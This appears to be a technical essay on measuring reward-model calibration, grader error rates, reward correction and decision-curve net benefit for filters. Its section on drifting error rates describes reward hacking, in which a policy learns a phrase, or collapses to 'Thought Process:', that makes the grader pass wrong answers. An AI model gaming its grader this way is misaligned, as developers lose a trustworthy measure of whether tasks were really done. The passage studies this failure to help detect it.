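The bracketed terms have a simple form. Suppose the model issues the value $P_k$ in a share $w_k$ of cases and the event happens in a fraction $f_k$ of them. By the identity in the propriety proof, any constant forecast $c$ for this group scores $(c-f_k)^2 + f_k(1-f_k)$ on average. For the recalibrated forecast, $c=f_k$ and the squared term vanishes. For the reference forecast, $c$ is the overall event rate $\bar{f}$. Subtracting cancels every $f_k(1-f_k)$ and leaves

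$$B(p) = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (P_k-f_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (f_k-\bar{f})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{f}(1-\bar{f})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is the squared calibration error, so despite its name a lower value is better. Resolution measures how far the model separates cases where the event is likely from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the data.

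Applying this to the 70/30 pairs means entering each pair twice, once in each order. The event is "people preferred the response listed first", which happens half the time overall. The 0.70 model gives it a probability of 0.70 in half the entries and 0.30 in the other half, which exactly matches the frequency in each half.

| Probability given to the majority's choice | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score | Uncertainty | Resolution | Reliability |
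|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 70% | 0 | 0.611 | 0.210 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 70% | 0.29 | 1.389 | 0.294 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.0841 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 0 | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The 0.70 and 0.99 models have the same resolution because they sort the pairs the same way. Their Brier scores differ only in the reliability term, by (0.99 − 0.70)² = 0.0841.

Siegert's identity also decomposes log loss, because it doesn't rely on any property specific to the Brier score. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proved that the decomposition of every proper score includes terms for reliability and resolution.

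### Why each pair belongs in both orders

Preference datasets usually store the chosen response first and the rejected one second. If an evaluator keeps that order, the event "people preferred the first response" occurs in every pair, which makes calibration meaningless.

In the running example, the 0.70 model would give the first response 0.70 on the pairs where the voter sided with the majority, and 0.30 on the others. The observed frequency is 100% in both bins, so the ECE is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The same calculation gives the 0.99 model an ECE of 0.304, so the overconfident model looks better calibrated. When the event always happens, ECE reduces to the average absolute error, which rewards overconfidence.

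This mistake doesn't change the Brier score or log loss, since they depend only on the probability given to the response the voter chose. But in the decomposition of the Brier score, uncertainty and resolution both drop to zero, and the 0.70 model's entire score of 0.210 wrongly appears as reliability error.

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward models' uncertainty, therefore includes every pair in both orders, with opposite labels. Randomly shuffling the order would also work on average, but it leaves some imbalance by chance. The reversed copies add no information, so confidence intervals should still use the original number of pairs.

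When each pair appears in both orders, any model that scores responses separately is automatically calibrated on average, because its average prediction and the average outcome are both 0.5. A language model that reads both responses together can still have a non-zero intercept if it favours whichever comes first.

### How ECE misleads

The coin-toss model in the table has an ECE of zero, but it can't pick the better response or guide a policy. ECE measures only reliability, so a model can get a low value by keeping its predictions near 0.5. The Brier score reveals this problem because it subtracts a term for resolution, which is zero for the coin-toss model.

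ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model predicts 0.62 on half the pairs, where people agree with it 78% of the time, and 0.78 on the other half, where they agree 62% of the time. With ten bins, the two groups fall in different bins and the ECE is 0.16. With five bins, both groups fall in the same bin, where the average prediction and the average frequency of agreement are both 0.70, so the ECE is zero.

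Narrow bins create the opposite problem. With 25 independent pairs in each bin, a perfectly calibrated model that predicts 0.70 would have an ECE of about 0.07 from chance alone. The same noise affects Murphy's terms. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition of the empirical score* shows that a decomposition computed from a sample overestimates what recalibration could achieve. Siegert notes that when the predictions in a bin differ, the three terms no longer add up to the Brier score of the original forecasts, though computing them as differences between scores restores the sum.

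Because ECE weights each bin by its size, it can hide large errors in rare predictions. Suppose a model predicts 0.50 on 95% of pairs, where people are evenly split, and 0.95 on the other 5%, where people agree with it only 60% of the time. Its ECE is only 0.0175, but its confident predictions are off by 35 percentage points. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) also reports a measure that gives every bin the same weight, which in this example would be 0.23 over the three occupied bins. However, this measure counts a bin with a handful of pairs as much as one with thousands.

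ECE is harder to interpret when a model predicts rankings of more than two responses. Five responses have 120 possible orderings, so most orderings get a tiny probability, and the absolute gaps between predicted and observed frequencies are tiny too. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) warns that ECE then approaches zero almost regardless of how good the calibration is. It recommends checking pairs first, since a model with a high ECE on pairs can't be calibrated on longer rankings.

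These problems can change which model appears best. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) compared five ways of estimating uncertainty in reward models for simulated control tasks. Their own method had the lowest ECE but the second-lowest Brier score. The comparison covered one task with three random seeds, so it is weak evidence about which method is better, but it shows that the two metrics can rank methods differently in practice.

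### Doubt and disagreement

Most preference datasets contain one vote per pair, which limits what any of these metrics can detect. For example, a reward model that always gives its favourite response a probability of 0.70 gets the same ECE, Brier score and log loss in two different populations. In the first, 70% of people prefer the model's favourite on every pair. In the second, everyone agrees about every pair, but they prefer the model's favourite on only 70% of pairs.

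A developer should respond differently to the two situations, because 0.70 is the best possible prediction if annotators really disagree, but a better model could reach a Brier score of zero if they are unanimous. Collecting a second vote on each pair would show which situation applies, since two annotators would agree on 58% of pairs in the divided population and on all pairs in the unanimous one.

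Statisticians call uncertainty from disagreement or chance aleatoric, and uncertainty from lack of knowledge epistemic. *RewardUQ* treats the Bradley–Terry probability as a description of disagreement and puts separate bounds around it for epistemic uncertainty. This division is reasonable, but it depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption, and one vote per pair can't confirm that assumption for individual pairs.

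Calibration is easier to measure for process reward models, which score partial solutions to a problem. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* completes each partial solution many times, which is like collecting many votes on each pair, and compares the predicted reward with the share of completions that succeed. The paper also reports a Brier score that counts only overestimates, which is sensible because optimisation tends to find responses that a reward model overrates.

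Even with many votes, a pooled preference rate can hide differences between groups of annotators. Suppose half the annotators belong to a group that prefers response A 90% of the time, and half to a group that splits evenly. A prediction of 0.70 is calibrated for the pool but wrong for both groups. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) addresses this by making the reward depend on the values behind each annotation and by learning a temperature for each value group. The score gap is divided by this temperature before it enters the Bradley–Terry formula. The method requires information about which values an annotation reflects, which ordinary preference data don't include.

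### What rescaling can repair

Training on single votes naturally leads to overconfidence. If a training pair has one label, the loss on that pair keeps falling however large the score gap grows, even if people would have been divided. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes probabilities that converge to 1 as a common failure of Bradley–Terry models, and adds a regularisation term to the loss to restrain the growth of the score gap at high probabilities.

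A simpler remedy is to correct the scores afterwards. Dividing the 0.99 model's scores by 5.4 turns every 0.99 into 0.70 and lowers its Brier score from 0.294 to 0.210. Its accuracy stays at 70% because the order hasn't changed. Forecasters have long known that statistical correction can always fix reliability in principle but can't improve resolution, as Zhu and Ebert point out. A reward model with good ranking and poor calibration is therefore usually a better starting point than one with the reverse.

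The correction needs labelled pairs, and a temperature fitted to pairs from a public benchmark may be wrong for the policy's own responses. A single temperature can't correct a model that is overconfident about long answers and underconfident about short ones, because it makes all predictions more confident or all of them less confident.

Reported calibration sometimes describes corrected probabilities rather than the raw model's. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on ordinary user conversations, computes ECE after converting score gaps into confidence with $\sigma(a \times \text{gap} + b)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry formula. This is a standard correction called Platt scaling. For preference pairs, the constant $b$ should be zero, because otherwise the probability that A beats B and the probability that B beats A don't sum to 1.

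The correction makes little or no difference for some uses. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, and in training with a KL penalty a developer can offset the change by adjusting $\lambda$. Much of what ECE measures is therefore an error of scale that the developer can offset, which helps to explain why ECE is only weakly linked to policy regret. Uneven miscalibration is more serious because it distorts the relative size of the gaps between scores, which no choice of $\lambda$ can correct.

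### Measured calibration of reward models

*RewardUQ* has the broadest design of the 2026 studies. It compares four methods: an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model, an ensemble of lightly fine-tuned copies, a Bayesian linear layer, and random dropout applied to the implicit reward of a DPO-trained policy. The underlying models range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but the two methods that need the most compute were tested only up to 4 billion. Training used three preference datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and the final test used RewardBench, a public benchmark of preference pairs.

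ECE was typically below 0.10, but the settings had already passed a filter that required an ECE of at most 0.05 on validation data, so the models were chosen partly for their calibration. The calibration curves show that smaller models placed most of their predictions near 0.5 and were slightly overconfident on the few pairs where their predictions were further from it. *RewardUQ* attributes the diminishing returns from larger models to greater overconfidence.

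The study also checks the bounds around each probability, using an error measure that counts only observed frequencies outside them. Bounds of 0 and 1 would always pass this test but convey no information, the same problem as with the coin toss. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a ranking score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. A prediction counts as confident if the score intervals of the two responses don't overlap.

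Thies and colleagues tested the Bradley–Terry reward models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, where each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones. They converted the four scores into probabilities that each response is the best, pooled these over prompts and positions, and computed ECE with ten bins. Their formula divides each reward by the sum of the four, which gives the Bradley–Terry probabilities only if the rewards are exponentiated scores. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, and the correlation was strong overall but weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that in these categories a small slip can make a response wrong, so confidence matches correctness less closely.

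Part of the correlation may follow from how ECE is calculated. Suppose a reward model puts almost all its probability on one of four responses and is right on 80% of prompts. Its chosen responses have a predicted probability near 1 and are correct 80% of the time, while the other three have predicted probabilities near 0 and are each correct 6.7% of the time. The pooled ECE is 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.067 = 0.10, half the error rate. Among very confident models, then, ECE mostly measures accuracy. A low ECE is more informative when reported with a Brier score.

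The largest improvement comes from *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026). Its reward models predict the probability of each rating from 1 to 9 for a response, instead of a single score. The probability that A beats B is the chance that a rating drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B. One variant also trains on labels that mark responses as bad, normal or good, and learns to rate each response in the matching third of the scale.

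| 32-billion-parameter model | Accuracy in the calibration test | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 baseline | 69.6% | 26.7% |
| Ordinal ratings | 81.0% | 10.6% |
| Ordinal ratings and quality labels | 90.9% | 5.2% |

These figures come from RewardBench responses, but the test compares predictions with the three quality levels, not votes on pairs. The best variant trained on labels of exactly this type, so some of its advantage is expected. The labels made the ratings better estimates of absolute quality but slightly worse at ranking responses on the paper's main benchmark, where the ordinal model scored 91.3% without them and 88.9% with them.

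The ECE values from the three studies aren't comparable because *RewardUQ* measured calibration on preferences between two responses, Thies and colleagues on the choice of the best of four, and the ordinal study on absolute quality. None of the studies trained policies with reward models of differing calibration to compare the results. *RewardUQ* deliberately left out policy training to separate the quality of the uncertainty estimates from the effects of the training algorithm.

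### The clinical case for calibration

Medicine has stronger evidence that calibration matters, because doctors often act on the probability itself. Van Calster and colleagues compare two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, which an earlier study had tested on two million British patients. Their AUCs were almost identical, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but QRISK2 was well calibrated while NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, doctors using QRISK2 would treat 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74. Doctors using NICE Framingham would treat 206, many of whom have a risk below that threshold.

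Miscalibration can mislead patients even when no threshold is involved. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of in vitro fertilisation, where a model that overestimates the chance of a live birth gives couples false hope even if it ranks them well.

They trace poor calibration to two main sources. One is a change of population, such as moving a model from a university hospital to a regional one where the disease is rarer. A reward model faces a similar change when it goes from its training pairs to a new policy's responses, or from one group of annotators to another. The other source is overfitting, which makes predictions too extreme on new cases. Training a preference model on single votes has a similar effect. Yet studies of machine learning models in medicine omit calibration more often than any other performance measure, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*,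 a review of risk scores in cardiac surgery.

The clinical argument also applies to any use of a reward model that depends on a fixed probability threshold. Suppose a developer keeps a new response for fine-tuning only if the reward model gives it at least a 90% chance of being preferred to a reference answer. If people would prefer each new response 70% of the time, the developer would keep none of them with the 0.70 model and all of them with the 0.99 model.

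## Sensitivity, specificity and net benefit as measures of decisions

A developer who keeps only the responses that a preference model scores above a fixed probability is using the model as a pass/fail grader. Many medical tests work the same way, and medical researchers count missed diseases and false alarms separately because the two errors have different consequences. Pairwise accuracy and the Brier score instead combine a grader's errors into one number.

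### A grader as a diagnostic test

A grader's sensitivity is the share of good responses that it passes. Its specificity is the share of bad responses that it fails, so the false-positive rate is one minus the specificity. The positive predictive value is the share of passed responses that are good. It depends directly on how many of the graded responses are good, while sensitivity and specificity do not.

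Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and the policy answers correctly 10% of the time. Of 1,000 responses, the grader passes 270 (27%), made up of 90 of the 100 correct ones and 180 of the 900 incorrect ones, so a third of the responses it passes are correct. If the policy improves to 50%, the grader passes 450 correct responses and 100 incorrect ones, so 82% of the responses it passes are correct. In both cases a pass multiplies the odds that a response is correct by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, but those odds start at 1 to 9 in the first case and 1 to 1 in the second.

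A failing grade becomes less reliable as the policy improves. When 90% of the policy's responses are correct, the same grader fails 170 out of 1,000, and 90 of those 170 are correct.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) measured these error rates for three public reward models after converting their scores into passes and fails. The tests used correct answers and copies of them with changed numbers or added bugs. The table adds the resulting predictive values and Youden's index $J$ (sensitivity minus the false-positive rate).

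| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | $J$ | Passes deserved at 10% success | Passes deserved at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 33% | 82% |
| AceMath-7B-RM (mathematics) | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 77% | 97% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM (mathematics) | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 26% | 76% |
| RM-Mistral-7B (code) | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 14% | 59% |

AceMath has the lowest sensitivity but by far the most trustworthy passes. When good responses are rare, specificity matters most, because there are so many bad responses to pass by mistake. (A policy's own mistakes may be harder to spot than a changed number, so these specificities could be optimistic.)

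For a developer who fine-tunes on the passed responses, the predictive value is simply the quality of the training data. Policy-gradient training is more forgiving, because it only requires correct responses to pass more often than incorrect ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a simplified version of GRPO in which a grader errs at random. If $p$ is the share of bad responses, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards and $\eta$ the learning rate, then

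$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

The policy improves if $J$ is positive, drifts if $J$ is zero and gets worse if $J$ is negative. Rad and colleagues found the same reversal around zero when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with artificially corrupted rewards. Training can therefore succeed in the worked example even though two in three passes are undeserved at the start.

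$J$ counts both error rates equally, but the two kinds of error aren't equally harmful. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of graders' errors, reports results from experiments by Rad and colleagues. At $J=0.3$, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. With clean rewards, it was 20.8.

### Correcting the reward

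If a developer knows the error rates, a simple formula removes the bias they cause. Let the observed reward be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and let the true reward $r^*$ be 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. With the worked example's grader, the observed reward averages 0.9 for correct responses and 0.2 for incorrect ones, or $0.2 + 0.7\,r^*$. Solving for $r^*$ gives

$$\text{corrected reward} = \frac{\text{observed reward} - 0.2}{0.7}$$

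In general, one scores a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, subtracts the false-positive rate (here 0.2), and divides by $J$ (here 0.7). A pass then scores 1.14 and a fail −0.29. Correct responses average 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1, and incorrect ones average 0. The same formula converts the policy's pass rate of 0.27 into its success rate, (0.27 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.10.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) used this correction to train agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. A vision-language model judged from the instruction and the final screenshot whether the agent had completed the task. Sumyk and Kosovan wrote 7,560 tasks, covering 42 applications on each of three operating systems, and set aside a third of them to measure the model's error rates. They then trained the agents with PPO, using either the raw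 or the corrected verdicts as the reward. The table shows the success rates of agents trained separately for each operating system.

| Benchmark | Before training | Raw verdicts | Corrected verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| OSWorld (Linux) | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

When one agent learned all three systems, the correction added only 1.4 to 2.0 points. The raw verdicts also worked surprisingly well on Linux, even though the evaluator correctly labelled only 48% of successes and 75% of failures, which gives a low but positive $J$ of about 0.23.

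It is unclear why the correction helped. It raises the value of every pass by the same amount, whether or not the pass was deserved. For an agent trained on one operating system, it is a single linear change to the reward, which leaves the best policy the same if episodes have a fixed length. It does change the size of the updates, which Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge can affect PPO in practice. They report one success rate per setup and no measure of variation between runs, so some of the gain may be chance.

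El Mansouri and colleagues point out that the correction has no effect in standard GRPO, because subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation cancels a linear change like this one. They therefore either changed the divisor or used a variant of GRPO that only subtracts the average. With this variant and AceMath as the grader, the correction raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 52.5% to 59.2%.

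That is a large gain, but the correction used the same error rates for every prompt, so it multiplied each response's advantage over its group by 1/0.588, or 1.7. This is equivalent to weakening the KL penalty by 41%, so the natural control is a run with raw rewards and a weaker penalty. The correction has a clearer purpose when error rates differ between types of task, because it then puts the rewards for those tasks on a common scale.

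### Why the error rates drift

The correction assumes that error rates stay fixed, but they depend on which responses the grader receives, and training changes the responses.

One reason is that better policies make subtler mistakes. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's solutions without access to the correct answers. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the incorrect solutions from the fairly weak Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Wrong solutions from weak models often contain contradictions, while those from strong models tend to be internally consistent. This evidence is indirect because the study compared different models, not one policy at different stages of training.

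A fall of that size would ruin the correction. If specificity dropped from 0.8 to 0.17 and the developer kept using the old formula, incorrect responses would earn an average of (0.83 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.90, compared with 1 for correct responses.

Sensitivity can change too, for instance if a developer moves to harder problems. Zhou and colleagues found that graders recognise fewer correct solutions as problems get harder, partly because they often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On hard problems, 39% of wrongful rejections involved a mistake in the grader's own solution.

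The policy may also learn to exploit the grader. Suppose 1% of incorrect responses contain a phrase that makes the grader always pass them, and the other 99% pass 19.2% of the time. The overall false-positive rate is about 20%, as in the worked example. But responses with the phrase pass more reliably than correct answers do, so training makes the phrase more common. Once half of all incorrect responses contain it, the false-positive rate is about 60%, although the grader hasn't changed. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which 94% of outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:", which the grader accepted.

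Drift isn't inevitable. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi trained models on programming tasks whose tests accept some incorrect programs. The share of false positives stayed flat during training in two model families and fell in a third. They conclude that the damage depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the errors.

A developer can check for drift by labelling a fresh sample of the policy's responses. For the worked example's grader, 100 correct and 100 incorrect responses would give $J$ to within about 0.10, which is enough to detect a large drop in $J$ but not a small change.

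### How a threshold encodes harm

Sensitivity and specificity don't account for how harmful each kind of error is. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) introduced a method that does, and it requires only the test data and a judgment of the relative harm of the two errors.

Take a filter that blocks harmful responses. A true positive is now a harmful response that the filter blocks, and a false positive is a harmless one that it blocks. Suppose blocking a harmful response does good worth $B$, and blocking a harmless one does damage worth $C$. If a response is harmful with probability $p$, blocking it is worthwhile when $pB$ exceeds $(1-p)C$. The break-even probability is the threshold $p_t$, which satisfies

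$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{C}{B}$$

A threshold of 0.1 corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, so a developer who blocks everything with at least a 10% chance of being harmful is treating a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is only four times as bad, the threshold is 0.2. Net benefit uses the same odds to weight false positives. For $n$ responses,

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\times\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

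Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful and the threshold is 0.1. Two reward models rank the responses identically, so their AUCs are equal, but the second gives lower probabilities of harm. The first flags 250 responses, of which 80 are harmful, and has a net benefit of 0.080 − 0.170/9 = 0.061. The second flags 60, of which 40 are harmful, and has a net benefit of 0.040 − 0.020/9 = 0.038. The second model is less useful only because its probabilities are too low for the threshold.

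A net benefit of 0.061 is as good as blocking 61 harmful responses per 1,000 with no false alarms. The baselines are blocking nothing, which always has a net benefit of 0, and blocking everything, which here has a net benefit of 0.100 − 0.900/9, also 0. A filter that does worse than either is not worth using. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) cites a prostate cancer model that underestimated risk and had a lower net benefit than taking a biopsy from every man with a raised blood marker.

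A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. A model that outputs probabilities flags different responses at each threshold, but the calculation is easier to follow if we keep the two sets of flags above fixed and vary the relative harm.

| Harm of a miss relative to a false alarm | Threshold | Flag 250 | Flag 60 | Block everything | Block nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 times | 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.039 | 0.053 | 0 |
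| 9 times | 0.10 | 0.061 | 0.038 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 times | 0.20 | 0.038 | 0.035 | −0.125 | 0 |
| Equal | 0.50 | −0.090 | 0.020 | −0.800 | 0 |

The stricter filter is better when misses are much worse than false alarms, and the more lenient one is better when the two errors are equally bad. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the lenient filter is worse than blocking everything.

Net benefit depends on the share of harmful responses as well as the harm ratio. Suppose only 1% of responses in ordinary use are harmful, and both filters keep the same sensitivity and specificity. At a threshold of 0.1, the strict filter's net benefit falls to −0.013, which is worse than having no filter, while the lenient filter's is 0.002. Testing the filters on a safety benchmark in which half the responses are harmful would not reveal this. Medical case–control studies have the same problem because researchers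 choose how many patients with the disease to include. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) adapts decision curves to such studies.

### The cost–loss model of forecast value

Weather forecasters use an equivalent method, the cost–loss model, which Allan Murphy analysed in the 1970s. Someone can pay a cost $C$ to protect against bad weather, or do nothing and risk a loss $L$. Protection is worthwhile when the probability of bad weather exceeds $C/L$. Compared with never protecting, acting on a correct warning saves $L-C$ and acting on a false alarm wastes $C$. Dividing the total saving by $L-C$ gives the number of correct warnings minus $C/(L-C)$ times the number of false alarms, which is net benefit with a threshold of $C/L$.

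In 2000 David Richardson applied the model to ensemble weather forecasts, using a relative value that is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts no better than the best fixed policy of always or never protecting. If $\pi$ is the share of cases in which the event happens, and $\text{NB}_0$ is the higher net benefit of the two fixed policies, then

$$\text{relative value} = \frac{\text{NB}-\text{NB}_0}{\pi-\text{NB}_0}$$

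At a threshold of 0.1, the two reward models have relative values of 0.061/0.1 = 0.61 and 0.038/0.1 = 0.38. These are also their values of $J$, because relative value equals $J$ whenever the threshold equals the event's frequency. $J$ therefore measures usefulness for only one harm ratio, and can mislead a developer whose ratio is different.

The Brier score also measures the average loss from decisions. If a false alarm at threshold $t$ has a loss of $t$ and a miss has a loss of $1-t$, the Brier score is twice the average loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A developer whose filter will never use a threshold above 0.1 should give the score little weight, because 90% of that range is irrelevant to the filter.

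### Objections to decision curves

Vickers and colleagues argue that nobody can act on a prediction without a threshold, even if nobody knows the right one. A predicted risk of 40% can't guide a decision if no one can tell whether that is high or low. People also don't have to agree on an exact value. In the example, flagging 250 responses is the best of the four options whenever a miss is between about 4 and 36 times as bad as a false alarm, so a developer who favours a ratio of 10 and one who favours 30 would choose the same filter. The argument is convincing as long as people can agree on a range before they see the curves. Choosing the threshold at which a model looks best gets this order backwards, which Vickers and colleagues call a frequent misunderstanding.

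A more serious problem for language models is that net benefit treats all harmful responses as equally bad. A mild insult and instructions for making a weapon shouldn't have the same threshold. Vickers and colleagues accept that the method makes simplifying assumptions and suggest a fuller decision analysis when its results are unclear. A developer could also draw a separate curve for each type of harm.

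Published decision curves often lack confidence intervals. Vickers and colleagues defend this with an analogy: a traveller in a hurry should choose a bus route that averages 30 minutes over one that averages 35, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. This reasoning holds for someone who must choose now, but a developer can often label more responses first. The difference of 0.023 between the two example reward models has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.011 to 0.036, which is narrow enough to act on. With 100 responses instead of 1,000, the interval would include zero. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) provides methods for calculating such intervals and correcting for overfitting.

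The basic formula also ignores the delay and computation involved in running the model. To account for these, Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many cases one would be willing to test to find one true positive if the test were perfect. A developer who would check 200 responses to catch one harmful response would subtract 1/200, or 0.005 per response, from the net benefit.

### Which uses have a threshold

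Net benefit applies directly when a score triggers an action at a fixed cutoff:

- A safety filter blocks a response if its probability of harm is too high.
- A data filter keeps a response for fine-tuning if it is likely enough to be good. Keeping the top 10% is different, because that cutoff moves with the scores and only their order matters.
- A system can abstain instead of giving an answer that is probably wrong. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, it should answer only when the probability of being right exceeds 75%.
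- A search can stop when it finds a good enough response, or when the chance of finding one no longer justifies the cost.

Best-of-N has no threshold and returns the highest-scoring response even if all N are terrible. Policy-gradient training has no threshold either, because it compares each score with a baseline and makes many small updates. A pass/fail grader has a cutoff, but during training its verdict is only a reward, and $J$ describes the strength of that reward better than net benefit does. It is therefore reasonable for Gupta and Joshi to recommend reporting error rates or $J$ for graders used in training, without asking for net benefit. A developer who uses the same grader as a filter should also calculate net benefit.

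Some systems both select and filter responses, for example by using a reward model to choose the best of 16 and releasing it only if it passes a grader. Error rates measured on ordinary responses then underestimate the grader's errors on the selected ones. If all 16 responses are wrong and the grader passes each with an independent probability of 20%, the chance that at least one passes is 97%. A reward model that makes the same mistakes as the grader will tend to select a wrong response that passes. An evaluator should therefore measure net benefit on the selected responses.

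### Calibrated step-by-step rewards

Deciding how long to search provides the most direct evidence that calibration can matter in practice. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, studied process reward models, whose scores for partial solutions can serve as probabilities of reaching the correct answer. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the number of independent attempts needed for a probability $C$ of at least one success is

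$$N = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}$$

rounded up. For a 99% chance, a problem with $p=0.5$ takes 7 attempts and one with $p=0.1$ takes 44. If a reward model predicts 0.5 when the truth is 0.1, the system stops after 7 attempts and has only a 52% chance of finding a correct answer.

Park and colleagues found that existing process reward models usually overestimated the chance that a partial solution would lead to a correct answer, especially for weak language models and hard problems. They generated partial solutions to 500 mathematics problems and completed each one many times to estimate its true chance of success. To correct the overestimates, they then retrained the reward model to predict several quantiles of that chance. They used the 10th percentile, a cautious estimate, to set the number of attempts, because too few attempts can miss the correct answer while too many only waste computing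 time.

Before calibration, the reward model was so overconfident that the system made about one attempt per problem. The table compares three ways of choosing the number of attempts, up to 64, on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Language model | Always 64 attempts | Number set by original probabilities | Number set by calibrated probabilities | Attempts used after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
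| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.6% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 64% of maximum |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.4% | 46.7% | 62.2% | 36% of maximum |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85.4% | 79.9% | 83.7% | 23% of maximum |

Each method used the original reward model to choose among the finished solutions, so the differences come from the number of attempts the system made, not from better ranking.

Whether the saving is worthwhile depends, as with net benefit, on how many saved attempts are worth one correct answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, calibrated stopping saves about 41 attempts per problem and lowers accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, so it loses one correct answer for roughly every 1,900 attempts saved. That is a good trade for casual use but perhaps a bad one for an important proof.

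The results are weaker on AIME, a harder competition. The calibrated system used 91% to 100% of the maximum number of attempts, so it saved few, and accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others. One model's accuracy fell from 26.7% to 18.0%, though differences like this are very noisy with only 60 problems. Calibration error fell sharply, but some of that improvement was easy to achieve. Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4% of these problems per attempt, so a reward model that always predicted failure would have an ECE of about 0.004, the same as the calibrated reward model's.

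The right probability also depends on which policy finishes the solution. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* splits a process reward model's error into two parts:

$$r - q_{\text{use}} = (r - q_{\text{train}}) + (q_{\text{train}} - q_{\text{use}})$$

Here $r$ is the predicted probability of success, $q_{\text{train}}$ is the true probability for the policy that generated the training data, and $q_{\text{use}}$ is the true probability for the policy now in use. Suppose the training policy completes a partial solution correctly 80% of the time and a weaker policy does so 30% of the time. A reward model that learned its training data perfectly would overestimate the weaker policy's chance by 50 percentage points. The paper found this kind of overestimation when a 2-billion-parameter model completed the solutions, on both familiar and unfamiliar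 types of problem. More training data from the original policy would reduce only the first part of the error, so a developer who changes the policy has to recalibrate the reward model.

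## How error in a reward becomes loss in the policy

A response can get a high score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Best-of-N and policy training favour high scores, so they select for both quality and error. How much true reward a policy loses depends on the balance between the two. In the simplest model of reward error, pairwise accuracy alone is enough to calculate that balance.

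### Normal noise

Wen and colleagues model the proxy reward as the true reward plus independent noise, $r = r^* + z$. The true reward and the noise are both normally distributed, with standard deviations of $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma$ across the responses to a prompt.

The reward model misranks two responses when the difference in noise outweighs the difference in true reward and points the other way. To find how often this happens, divide the difference in true reward by $\sigma_r$ and the difference in noise by $\sigma$, and plot the results as a point on a plane. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. Misranked pairs fill two opposite wedges, each with an angle of $\arctan(\sigma/\sigma_r)$, out of a full turn of $2\pi$. Therefore

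$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_r}\right)$$

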